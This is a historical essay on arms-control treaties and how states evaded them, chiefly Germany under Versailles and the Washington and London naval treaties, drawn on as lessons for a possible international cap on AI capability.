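# Treaty limits on military technology, how states cheated on them, and what this implies for caps on AI

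## What an arms limit is and how a state can get round it

Arms control is an agreement between states to restrict the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. The agreement is usually a treaty, but *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre) also counts tacit understandings, such as American and Soviet restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003) dates the modern practice from the Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907, which tried to restrain military spending and the conduct of war. The victors of the First World War then imposed reductions on the defeated countries. In the 1930s, states negotiated over every category of weapon at the World Disarmament Conference, which collapsed in 1937. After 1945 governments focused mainly on limiting nuclear weapons, and the end of the Cold War led to a burst of further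 agreements.

An agreement about artificial intelligence might take a similar form, with governments promising to hold AI systems near human level while researchers learn to make more capable ones safe. Nobody has tried this, so the obvious evidence on whether governments would keep the promise is the past century of limits on warships, missiles, nuclear tests and germ weapons. That record looks discouraging at first. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that states have mostly armed without agreed limits, at a cost of about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016, even where a deal would have left both sides better off. Many of the states that did accept limits cheated on them.

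### The parts of a limit

An arms limit has to apply to something measurable. The parties worry about military power, but nobody can measure that directly, so they limit a proxy, a quantity they expect to rise and fall with it. The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 capped the tonnage of warships. For AI, one candidate is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The limit works only as well as the proxy tracks what the parties care about. A shipyard can get more fighting power out of each ton, and a laboratory can get more capability out of each operation, without exceeding the limit.

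The treaty also needs a counting rule, which defines how to measure the quantity. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a verification handbook from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gives the example of an agreement that starts from 35,000 troops and requires a cut of 10 per cent a year for five years. If the 10 per cent refers to the original force, 17,500 soldiers remain at the end, but if it refers to the previous year's force, about 20,700 do. A state could therefore keep about 3,200 more soldiers under the second reading, which would be a violation under the first. Real treaties face harder counting problems. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, required the parties to put aircraft on open display so that each could tell the other's heavy bombers from its former heavy bombers.

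The figure of 35,000 in the handbook's example is a declaration, a party's own statement of what it has. Declarations usually cover places as well as numbers. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must declare all facilities connected with chemical weapons, which are then called declared sites. Even a false declaration is useful to the other parties, because it commits the state to a specific claim that a photograph or a visit can disprove.

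Verification means gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. Some of this information comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and signals intelligence. They are attractive largely because a state needs nobody's permission to use a satellite. UNIDIR notes that the phrase is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services know, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Agreements between Washington and Moscow forbade each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, and START I required a party, on request, to open the roofs of its missile silos so that the other side could count the missiles by satellite. Satellites are poor at detecting underground sites and small activities inside large complexes, and a state can do suspicious work at night.

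Those gaps are the reason for on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors. Most visits are routine and imply no suspicion. In a challenge inspection, one party demands the visit because it suspects another of a violation. A host with enough warning can move the evidence, yet a challenge inspection is likely to start more slowly than an ordinary short-notice one. In multilateral treaties, a council of members usually has to approve the visit first (a "green light" rule) or can block it ("red light"). The host can then argue over procedure or stall. According to UNIDIR, states had seldom used challenge inspections by 2003.

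No system of checking catches every violation. The handbook's standard is a fair chance of catching one big enough to matter militarily while the other states still have time to act.

The other parties to a treaty might not act against a state that cheats. No authority stands above states to punish it, as Dunworth (2019) observes in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. Often the other parties have to respond on their own or let the matter drop.

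Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) that the risk of detection does not deter a state from cheating unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a magazine article the next year, and Roberts (2001) returned to that article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which only put the injured side back where it would have been without the treaty, from punitive measures, which leave the cheat worse off than before.

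Simple arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Let p be the chance of detection, G the gain from cheating that nobody notices, and L the loss that the others inflict on a cheat they catch. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If the response to a violation only restores the military balance, a state caught cheating loses roughly nothing, so cheating is worthwhile unless inspectors are certain to detect it. Iklé put the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the loss from being caught is large, mediocre inspectors are enough. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the loss need only match the gain from cheating. But punishment also hurts the punisher, who must spend more on defence and risk a sharper military competition, and Iklé was pessimistic about governments' willingness to accept this. Governments sometimes do punish violations, and Robert Gallucci,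 who negotiated for the United States in the North Korean nuclear crisis of the early 1990s, credited sanctions with helping to move the North's leaders towards the decisions Washington wanted.

### Kinds of limit

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort limits by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply, from access to the underlying technology through development and stockpiling to use in war. For studying cheating, it is more useful to sort them by what a state must give up. A limit on quantity, such as New START's ceilings on long-range nuclear weapons, restricts how many of a weapon a state may keep. A limit on quality restricts the weapon's properties. In 1899, for example, states renounced bullets that expand in the body but kept ordinary ones. A limit on testing works indirectly, by denying a state the experiments it would want before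 trusting a new design. A ban on possession, like the one on anti-personnel mines, forbids the weapon altogether.

Bans are almost always easier to check than ceilings. Under a ban, one forbidden missile proves a violation, while under a ceiling of 500, an inspector who finds a missile still has to count the rest. UNIDIR reports that this encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to ban them entirely. Tagging every permitted item gives a ceiling some of the same advantage, because any untagged item is then a violation. The advantage of a ban shrinks when the forbidden thing resembles a permitted one. Roberts gives the example of biological weapons, where the law allows defensive work that is hard to distinguish from offensive work. A cap that held AI near human level would be a limit on quality and would fully share this difficulty, because states would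 lawfully own many AI systems and an inspector would have to show that a particular one was too capable.

Limits also differ in how a state came to accept them. Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991 had lost wars, and the victors could demand access that they would never have granted in return. When equals negotiate, each side has to open its own territory to the same extent as the other, so they agree to weaker inspections. But each side gains the other's restraint by complying, and knows that the other can build up too if the deal fails. A defeated state gets much less for complying, and it may only need to wait until the victors lose interest. An AI agreement among the leading powers would be negotiated, so the Cold War treaties are a closer comparison than the terms that victors set in 1919.

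### Breach, circumvention, breakout and withdrawal

A breach is an act that the treaty forbids. The clearest large example is the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran after joining the 1972 ban. The remedy is to detect breaches and penalise them, but some breaches are accidents or come from honest disagreement over wording, and a harsh response to an accident can wreck the whole arrangement. Something similar happened in 1940 to an informal understanding under which Germany and Britain held back from bombing cities. In August, German crews strayed off target and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and, according to Lamberth and Scharre, all attempts at restraint ended.

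Circumvention means gaining what a treaty was meant to prevent without breaking its wording. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas, but only gas released by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which was technically allowed. Better inspectors would not have helped, because there was no forbidden act to find. The remedy is to draft the treaty more carefully, or to amend it once somebody has found a loophole. The later ban on blinding lasers avoids one such loophole by defining the forbidden weapon by its purpose, instead of setting a power threshold that engineers could design around. Presumably this makes inspection harder, because a laser's power is easier to measure than its purpose.

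Breakout is a fast move past a limit, often prepared while the state still observes that limit. A country with a large chemical industry may own no chemical weapons and still be able to make them quickly, and Roberts sees such latent civilian capacity as a source of breakout risk in biological and conventional arms as well. Since the preparations may be legal, the risk depends on how long the state needs to get from the first visible sign to a dangerous advantage, and how long the other parties need to react. A treaty can lengthen the first period by limiting factories and stocks as well as finished weapons, and the other parties can shorten the second by keeping their own programmes ready to restart.

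A state can end its obligation openly by lawfully withdrawing from the treaty. If it complied until it left, it has not cheated, and the remedies are political. The treaty can require a notice period, which gives time for bargaining, or offer benefits that a state loses by leaving. In practice, the categories overlap. North Korea tried to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when its weapons programme was already in dispute, and a state that has prepared a breakout may well announce its withdrawal as part of it.

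### What is missing from the record

Historians know only about the arms-treaty violations that were detected at the time or came to light later, after the state lost a war, changed its government or produced a well-informed defector. The count of known violations is therefore a minimum. A treaty with no known violations may have had honest parties, or its inspectors may have missed the cheating.

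Accusations of cheating can also be mistaken, and other governments may not believe them. In the 1980s the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the "Yellow Rain" affair), but it failed to convince many friendly governments. The Clinton administration had similar trouble convincing others that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was involved in weapons work. Roberts cautions that governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in a punishment, so their disbelief does not prove the accused state innocent.

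Suspicious behaviour is not proof of cheating either. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide, but expected the United States to use what the inspectors saw to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

A subtler bias comes from which treaties exist at all. Coe and Vaynman find that most of the superpowers' agreements covered arms that each side could monitor from outside, because inspections threatened to expose too much else. Arms that were hard to monitor mostly had no limits. The historical record therefore has more limits on battleships and missile silos than on things a state can make inside an ordinary building. Applying its average success rate to software will probably give too optimistic an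 estimate.

With those cautions in mind, a reader can compare very different cases by asking the same four questions about each. The first is what was counted, which identifies the proxy and the counting rule, and often the first loophole. The second is who could see a violation, since a rival's satellites can detect some violations while only an insider could report others. The third is what cheating gained. Timing matters as well as size, because a modest illegal advantage just before a war may be worth more than a large one in a peaceful decade. The fourth is what the other states did when they found out. NIPP (2021), an American research institute on defence policy, asked a longer list of questions about past violations, and the responses it considered range from inaction and accommodation through renegotiation and economic sanctions to military action. It also asked what the violator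 did to fend off the response, and whether the violator cared more about the outcome than the states trying to enforce the treaty.

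## Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, 1919 to 1939

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919, accepting limits on nearly every part of its armed forces. The army could have at most 100,000 men, and the government could use them only to keep order and guard the frontiers. The treaty banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and any military or naval air force. It allowed a navy of 15,000 men with six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. A replacement battleship could displace no more than 10,000 tons, while the main naval powers later allowed themselves 35,000.

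The treaty's drafters anticipated evasion. They required German sailors to serve for twelve years and naval officers for twenty-five, so that Germany could not build a large reserve by training men briefly and sending them home. They barred clubs and schools from giving military training. Only Allied-approved factories could make arms, and Germany could not import or export arms or send military missions abroad.

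### The control commissions

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, the navy and the air force, checked that Germany was carrying out these terms. The military commission, under the French general Nollet, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. In August 1921 the naval commission still had 236 officers, but the air commission had shrunk from 258 to 70. In *Disarmament in Perspective*, a 1968 study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Burns and Urquidi agree with a British member of the military commission that this was too few.

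*Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, the U.S. State Department's annotated text, shows that Article 205 let the commissions go to "any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked, and Germany paid their costs. UN inspectors had comparable rights in Iraq after 1991. But the Allied commissions could only inspect and audit, so when they found a violation, they had to ask the Allied governments to act.

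The treaty also confined the commissions to clauses that carried a deadline, only about half of the military terms. The permanent bans on making tanks and gas had no deadline, and it was unclear which Allied body would check them. The commissions started late because the treaty took effect on 10 January 1920, more than six months after Germany signed it. In the meantime, hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians. The Germans said they had destroyed other weapons before the inspectors arrived, but nobody could confirm it.

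The inspectors also had to decide what counted as the "war material" that the treaty required Germany to surrender. General Morgan, one of the British inspectors, asked whether it included a field kitchen, or an ingot of gun steel that nobody had yet bored. His colleague General Bingham noted that practically the same machinery made sporting rifles and military ones.

German officials obstructed the inspectors mostly by wasting their time. Sometimes a liaison officer failed to turn up, which gave the commander of a barracks an excuse to refuse entry. At other times the officer put off a visit by warning that a crowd might attack. In January 1921 the naval commission complained of "continuous and increasing obstruction" and reported that the destruction of war material had almost stopped. Crowds in Ingolstadt and Passau stoned Allied vehicles in late 1922. Bingham, who reported those attacks,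 called them abnormal and thought the work had otherwise gone smoothly.

The commissions caught violations, including 57 civil aircraft that four factories had built or were building without permission, guns of 77 mm calibre in production at the Krupp works in Essen, and submarine conning towers that one firm was making, allegedly for a Dutch customer. But most of the complaints in 1920–22 concerned missed deadlines, and by August 1921 the Allies' military advisers accepted that the army was down to 100,000 men. The U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material (Art. 164 to 172)* reprints a German list of what the commissions received, including about 6 million rifles and carbines, 130,558 machine guns and 15,714 warplanes. The list comes from Hitler's speech of 16 March 1935, the day he brought back conscription, so he had a reason to make Germany's disarmament look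 thorough.

In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had defaulted on reparations. The Germans stopped cooperating, and inspection ceased for nearly two years. In June 1925 more than a hundred disarmament questions were still open. By December 1926 the governments had settled more than half of them, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section V.—General articles (Art. 211 to 213)*, and they agreed to withdraw the military commission while talks continued on fortifications and war material. The military commission left on 31 January 1927, after the naval commission in September 1924 and the last air inspectors in August 1926.

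From then on the Council of the League of Nations could order an investigation by majority vote. It never ordered one in Germany, which had joined the Council in 1926. The only case under these rules concerned Hungary, after Austrian customs officers in 1928 found five wagonloads of machine-gun parts labelled "machine parts". The Council never established where the parts were going.

### Work abroad and under civilian cover

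The inspectors could go anywhere in Germany but not beyond its borders, and the army took advantage of this by dealing with the Soviet Union. General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander from 1920 to 1926, wrote in September 1922 that the German government must have no official knowledge of these dealings. But a later study that Burns and Urquidi cite found that the leading members of each cabinet knew in general terms what the army was doing, and that some helped.

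In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract for the Junkers company to build aircraft in the Soviet Union. Three secret sites followed:

| Site | Purpose | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lipetsk | Training fighter pilots | 1926–33 |
| Kama, near Kazan | Training tank commanders | 1929–33 |
| Tomka, near Volsk | Testing poison gas | 1926–33 or 1928–31 (accounts differ) |

Germany's sites in the Soviet Union were schools and test grounds, far too small to equip an army. Lipetsk, for example, had six or seven Albatros L 78 reconnaissance aircraft, and at least four crashed. Krupp and Rheinmetall built only four prototypes of a light tank in 1930, which they called a "light tractor". After the Nazis took power in 1933, Germany closed the schools and trained its tank and air crews at home. The Red Army kept the Tomka site and expanded it into Russia's main centre for chemical warfare.

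In 1922 the German navy began to subsidise a design bureau in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, which followed the latest developments in submarine construction while the treaty barred Germany from owning submarines. A Krupp memorandum that surfaced after the Second World War describes a formal agreement between the company and the defence ministry, dated January 1922, to evade the treaty together. Burns and Urquidi point out that the historian who quoted the memorandum offered no documentary evidence of the agreement itself.

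Some of this activity circumvented the treaty and some breached it. The treaty forbade Germany to make tanks on its own soil or to acquire submarines, but it did not clearly forbid a German firm to do such work in another country. Burns and Urquidi conclude that private production abroad was a "legal" way round the restrictions, even with a military subsidy. The flying school at Lipetsk, which the army ran for its own pilots, looks like a plain breach, because the treaty barred the German armed forces from having an air arm anywhere and from sending air missions abroad.

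Inside Germany, the legal army, the Reichswehr, hid weapons and gave arms, money and training to an illegal paramilitary force called the "black Reichswehr". German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* dates this support from the very beginning, but Burns and Urquidi doubt that the army gave such groups much help before 1923 except in emergencies. During one emergency in 1921, when Polish insurgents fought German volunteers in Upper Silesia, Seeckt ordered that officers in civilian clothes stand ready and that the volunteers receive weapons.

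Inspectors had trouble classifying many of these groups. Veterans could legally form a club if it did nothing military, and the Germans described some armed groups as auxiliary police. In 1920 the Allies agreed to a police force of 150,000, which was 50 percent larger than the army, and a year later Allied advisers complained that it was too military.

Civil aviation was another possible cover, because civil pilots already have many of the skills of military pilots. The Allies saw this danger, and an agreement of May 1926 allowed at most 36 German soldiers and sailors to hold a pilot's licence over six years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*. Nobody counted the pilots at Lipetsk, which opened the same year.

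Seeckt's most useful preparation may have been training the permitted army of 100,000 as a cadre, a core of experienced men around whom a much larger force could form later. Inspectors could not have detected this by counting soldiers.

### The Deutschland class

In the late 1920s the navy began building three armoured ships, *Deutschland*, *Admiral Scheer* and *Admiral Graf Spee*, to replace its old battleships. The treaty capped their displacement at 10,000 tons but did not limit the calibre of their guns, so the designers gave each ship six 28 cm guns. To save weight, they welded much of the hull and used diesel engines. All of this was lawful. The ships, which became known as "pocket battleships", had something like the striking power of a battleship.

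The three ships also exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, although the German navy claimed that they did not. Fully loaded, they displaced 14,290, 15,180 and 16,020 tons, including fuel. The Versailles treaty had no rule for measuring a ship's displacement, but the naval treaties of the period used standard displacement, which excludes fuel. By that measure, estimates that put the excess at several thousand tons are probably too high.

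Nobody could check the figure. The treaty had obliged Germany to give its warship designs to the naval commission, but the Allies had dissolved that commission about four years before work began on *Deutschland*. The notes in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, which run up to the outbreak of war in 1939, still repeat the false claim that the ships were within 10,000 tons.

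### Why Britain and France did not act

The Allied governments knew a good deal about Germany's violations. Officials and journalists accused Germany of violating the treaty throughout the period, and its collaboration with the Soviet Union became public in 1926. The Allies still withdrew the military commission a few months later, and Lipetsk operated for another six years.

Britain and France had disagreed about Germany's motives from the start. At a conference in San Remo in April 1920, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, and his Italian colleague, Francesco Nitti, argued that the German government was mostly unable to meet its obligations. The French premier, Alexandre Millerand, thought it was unwilling. A missed deadline was a reason to allow more time if Germany was doing its best, but a reason for sanctions if it was cheating. The inspectors could not settle the matter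 because they were divided too. Bingham said that, apart from the guns at Essen, he could not point to any definite violation of the disarmament clauses, while the officers inspecting fortifications thought the delays were calculated. That June, Lloyd George had an accusation of "bad faith" in a draft Allied statement on Germany changed to "lack of goodwill".

When the Allies agreed on a threat, it worked. In May 1921 they jointly warned that they would occupy the Ruhr, Germany gave in, and by the autumn it had carried out most of the terms. When France and Belgium occupied the region in 1923, Britain did not take part and Allied inspections stopped for nearly two years. The occupation supports Iklé's point that punishment also harms the punisher. The Locarno treaties of 1925 began a reconciliation with Germany, which gave Britain and France even less reason to quarrel over hidden weapons.

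Germany also had a grievance that many people abroad found reasonable. In 1919 its delegation offered to abolish conscription if other states did the same within two years. The Allies imposed the limits on Germany alone but told the Germans that general disarmament would follow. It never did. Burns and Urquidi think this did much to prepare the British and American public to accept Germany's renunciation of the limits.

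### Open repudiation and the naval agreement

On 9 March 1935 the German government announced that it had an air force. A week later it brought back conscription and said that it would more than triple the army. The League Council condemned the conscription law and did nothing else. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised.

Britain responded by negotiating a new limit on Germany's navy. Under the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935, Germany could build up to 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets, and up to 45 per cent in submarines, which Versailles had banned. The other parties to the peace treaty had not released Germany from its naval clauses, but Britain's consent meant the clauses no longer had any practical effect. In exchange, Britain got a limit that Germany had at least agreed to.

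Germany also cheated on this agreement. Its share allowed five heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each, but the ones it completed displaced more than 18,000 tons fully loaded, a difference that fuel alone is unlikely to explain. Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, the maximum it had accepted in a further agreement with Britain in July 1937. Her real standard displacement was about 41,000 tons, some 17 per cent more. In June 1938 the two governments raised the maximum to 45,000 tons because Japan appeared to be building bigger ships. Germany could then have admitted the true figure without exceeding the limit for a single ship. But the earlier agreement also capped the fleet's total tonnage, so understating *Bismarck*'s displacement left Germany more tonnage for other ships.

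Hitler denounced the naval agreement on 28 April 1939 and suggested that a new one might be desirable. The British government replied by asking how he would ensure that neither side could end the new agreement without the other's consent.

### What the limits achieved

Germany is the natural example for the argument that limits on a defeated state last only as long as the victors enforce them, and the dates fit. Inspectors left in January 1927, the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, and by the spring of 1936 the military clauses no longer constrained Germany.

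Inspection delayed German rearmament while it lasted. Germany surrendered an enormous quantity of weapons and could evade the limits only on a small scale or abroad. Burns and Urquidi report that, judging by captured German documents, the inspection commissions uncovered all the significant infractions of 1920–22, though they add that people who violate treaties may not record what they did. The commissions did miss Germany's contacts with the Soviet Union, but in those years these had hardly gone beyond negotiation and planning.

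Inspection was probably only part of the reason Germany rearmed slowly. Germany kept its air and tank schools in the Soviet Union until 1933, six years after the inspectors left, so the army evidently still feared what the Allies would do if they discovered such work in Germany. The country was also poor and politically unstable for much of the 1920s, and might have rearmed slowly even without inspection.

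The delay still cost the Allies little, because they charged Germany for the three commissions, which cost about 29 million gold marks in all. The inspectors could not take away Germany's expertise. The warplanes it surrendered would have been obsolete by 1935, but it kept the officers, engineers and firms it needed to rearm. Better inspection might have exposed Lipetsk earlier or caught the extra tonnage in the *Deutschland* class, but it would have made no difference in March 1935, when Hitler announced the violations himself.

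## The naval treaties and their tonnage limits, 1922 to 1936

Less than three years after disarming Germany, the main victors of the First World War agreed to limit their own navies. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers and set a maximum size for warships of every kind. At a conference in London in 1930, the three largest naval powers extended the caps on total tonnage to smaller ships. The limits in both treaties expired at the end of 1936.

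These five states were undefeated, and none would have let a foreign commission inspect its shipyards. Each navy built its ships at home and reported their tonnage to the others.

### The bargain at Washington

In 1921 the three largest navies were planning to build warships in a race that none of their governments wanted to pay for. The US Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history. Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which carried a battleship's guns but were faster and usually had thinner armour. On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by proposing a ten-year halt to construction and listing the ships that each navy should scrap. Munson, an American naval officer who has written about the intelligence work behind the conference, writes that the head of the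 British delegation had to settle his country's policy while waiting to reply.

Hughes offered to give up 846,000 tons of American ships. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), which takes its figures from Burns and Urquidi, puts the final cuts at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan. Much of this tonnage was not yet afloat. Fifteen of the thirty ships on Hughes's American list were still under construction, and eight of the twenty-five on his Japanese list existed only as plans.

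*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) argues that Britain and Japan accepted the limits largely because they expected to lose a shipbuilding race with the United States. When Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, asked Tokyo whether he could give way, senior naval officials replied that Japan obviously could not compete with the United States in numbers.

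The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States, gives these totals in tons of 2,240 pounds. "Capital ships" means battleships and battlecruisers.

| Power | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
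| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Munson and Costlow both give 500,000 and 300,000 tons for the three largest navies. These figures preserve the treaty's ratio but are lower than its actual limits.

The treaty also limited individual ships. A new battleship could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches. A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, although each power could build two of up to 33,000. Any other warship could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, but the treaty did not limit how many of these a navy could have.

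The treaty listed the capital ships each power could keep, and each had to dispose of the rest. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, a navy had to strip a condemned ship of its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio, and either its side armour or its engines. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship or break it up, apart from one that it could keep as a target. For ten years no power could start building a new battleship, except for two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements.

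### The ratio and why Japan resented it

The tonnage totals for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. The difference mattered because its planners expected the American fleet to cross the Pacific to fight them, and thought a fleet attacking from that far away would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. The Americans would have 1.43 times Japan's strength (10/7) if Japan had 70 per cent, just short of what they would need, but 1.67 times (10/6) if Japan had 60 per cent.

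American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables during the conference. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the cables confirmed press reports from Tokyo about what Japan would require to accept 60 per cent. Kato asked for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific and got one. The United States could build no new bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain could build none in Hong Kong, so an American fleet that reached Japanese waters would have nowhere nearby to refuel and repair. Japan also kept *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

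These terms made Japan very secure at home. Hall (1982) judges in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation* that the fortification clause assured Japanese superiority off the China coast. Many Japanese officers still regarded the ratio as a humiliation. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, no relation of the minister, wept on the day Japan accepted it and shouted that war with America had begun. The navy split into a "treaty faction", which thought Japan would do worse in an unrestricted arms race, and a "fleet faction", which wanted 70 per cent or no treaty.

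Hall calls the ratio a disastrous mistake. It embarrassed the Japanese politicians who favoured working with the West, and it still did not give Britain and the United States enough ships to fight Japan on equal terms in the western Pacific. The fortification clause, which Japan had demanded as compensation for the ratio, is surely partly to blame.

### Counting by weight

The treaty required each power to tell the others when it laid down and when it finished each new capital ship or carrier, and to give the ship's displacement, length, beam (width) and draught (depth in the water) on both dates. It contained no right of inspection and set up no body to hear complaints.

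According to Hall, the negotiators hardly saw verification as a problem because warships were few, large and slow to build, and a navy could neither hide them easily nor convert merchant ships into them. A foreign military attaché could count Japan's battleships from a harbour wall, but their weight was much harder to establish.

A ship displaces its own weight of water, and that weight changes with its load. The treaty therefore defined "standard displacement" as the weight of the ship complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with the ammunition, stores, food and drinking water it would carry in war, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare fresh water for the boilers).

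Leaving fuel out of the tonnage limits helped the navies that had the furthest to sail. A British cruiser protecting trade in the Indian Ocean, or an American battleship crossing the Pacific, needed much more fuel than an Italian ship in the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, the long-range navies would have had to give up guns or armour to carry it.

Designers soon took advantage of the rule. A ship could have huge fuel tanks without using any of its permitted tonnage, and tanks along the sides also absorbed some of the blast from a torpedo. The designers of *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the two battleships that Britain was allowed to build, included protective compartments that the crew could fill with water, and left the water out of the declared weight.

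The rule also made false declarations hard to expose, because a warship at sea always has fuel on board and so is never at its standard displacement. Suppose a cruiser is 640 feet long and 60 feet wide. Because its ends taper, it covers about 27,000 square feet of water. Since 35 cubic feet of sea water weigh a ton, the ship sinks one foot deeper for about every 770 tons it carries. An illegal 2,500 tons of armour and machinery would therefore lower it by a little over three feet, about as much as a full load of fuel would. An observer who measured the draught from the quay could not tell whether the extra depth came from fuel or from illegal weight.

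### The allowance for old ships

Since the powers would keep their old battleships for many years, the treaty let them add up to 3,000 tons to each for defence against aircraft and submarines. The extra weight could go into thicker decks or into "bulges", compartments along the outside of the hull that set off a torpedo before it reached the main structure. The treaty barred most navies from changing the side armour or the size and number of the main guns.

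The allowance of 3,000 tons per ship let Japan add up to 30,000 tons across its ten capital ships, nearly the weight of another battleship, and let the United States add up to 54,000 tons across its eighteen. These additions were lawful, but the treaty's wording caused arguments. Britain objected when the Americans proposed to make their old guns tilt higher and so fire further, because the treaty forbade changes to the "general type of mounting".

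The United States stretched the allowance more boldly for its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which it converted from unfinished battlecruisers. Each displaced about 36,000 tons, although the treaty's maximum was 33,000. The US Navy listed them at 33,000 and claimed the other 3,000 under the modernisation clause, which covered carriers as well as battleships but was meant for rebuilding ships a navy already had.

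### The race moves to smaller ships

Navies quickly began building cruisers up to the limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. A navy that could build any number of cruisers had every reason to make each one as large as the treaty allowed, since an opponent was likely to do the same. Hall writes that the treaty almost entirely determined the design of these ships, which people came to call "Washington" or "treaty" cruisers. The same incentive shaped Germany's *Deutschland* class even more strongly, under the different limits of the Versailles treaty.

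Japan gained most from the change. Its navy planned to use heavy cruisers as partial substitutes for the battleships it could not have. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, thought these cruisers were faster, longer-ranged and more heavily gunned than American ones. The navies also put more effort into destroyers and submarines. All of this circumvented the treaty, which capped the total tonnage of only two kinds of ship.

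Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers but failed to agree. Britain wanted 70, preferably small, to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. Admiral Hilary Jones of the US Navy threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth". By 1929, in Hall's view, Britain and the United States were on the brink of a cruiser race with each other.

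### The London Treaty of 1930

The Wall Street crash of October 1929 gave all three governments a strong reason to save money. They signed a new treaty in London on 22 April 1930. It extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936, took nine more capital ships out of service and limited the total tonnage of the smaller classes. The treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* divides heavy from light cruisers at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches. The last column below is calculated from the tonnages.

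| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The overall share was as close to the 70 per cent Japan wanted as the negotiators could get without conceding it. They also softened the 60 per cent ratio for heavy cruisers. The United States could have eighteen and Japan twelve, but the Americans agreed to complete only fifteen by 1935 and to spread the last three over the following years. Until then Japan would have heavy cruiser tonnage equal to about 72 per cent of the American total.

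The London Treaty closed some gaps in the Washington Treaty. The earlier definition of an aircraft carrier began at 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards a navy's total. Japan had started to build one, *Ryujo*, planned at about 8,000 tons. The London Treaty counted carriers of any size.

The 1930 London Naval Treaty also created new loopholes. It exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan responded with torpedo boats just under that weight that carried nearly the weapons of a small destroyer. Because the treaty divided cruisers by gun calibre, a navy could still build a "light" cruiser of 10,000 tons and arm it with many 6-inch guns. Britain, the United States and Japan all built large light cruisers. France and Italy did not accept the totals for smaller ships, so an "escalator clause" let any of the other three exceed its own totals if construction by an outside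 power threatened it.

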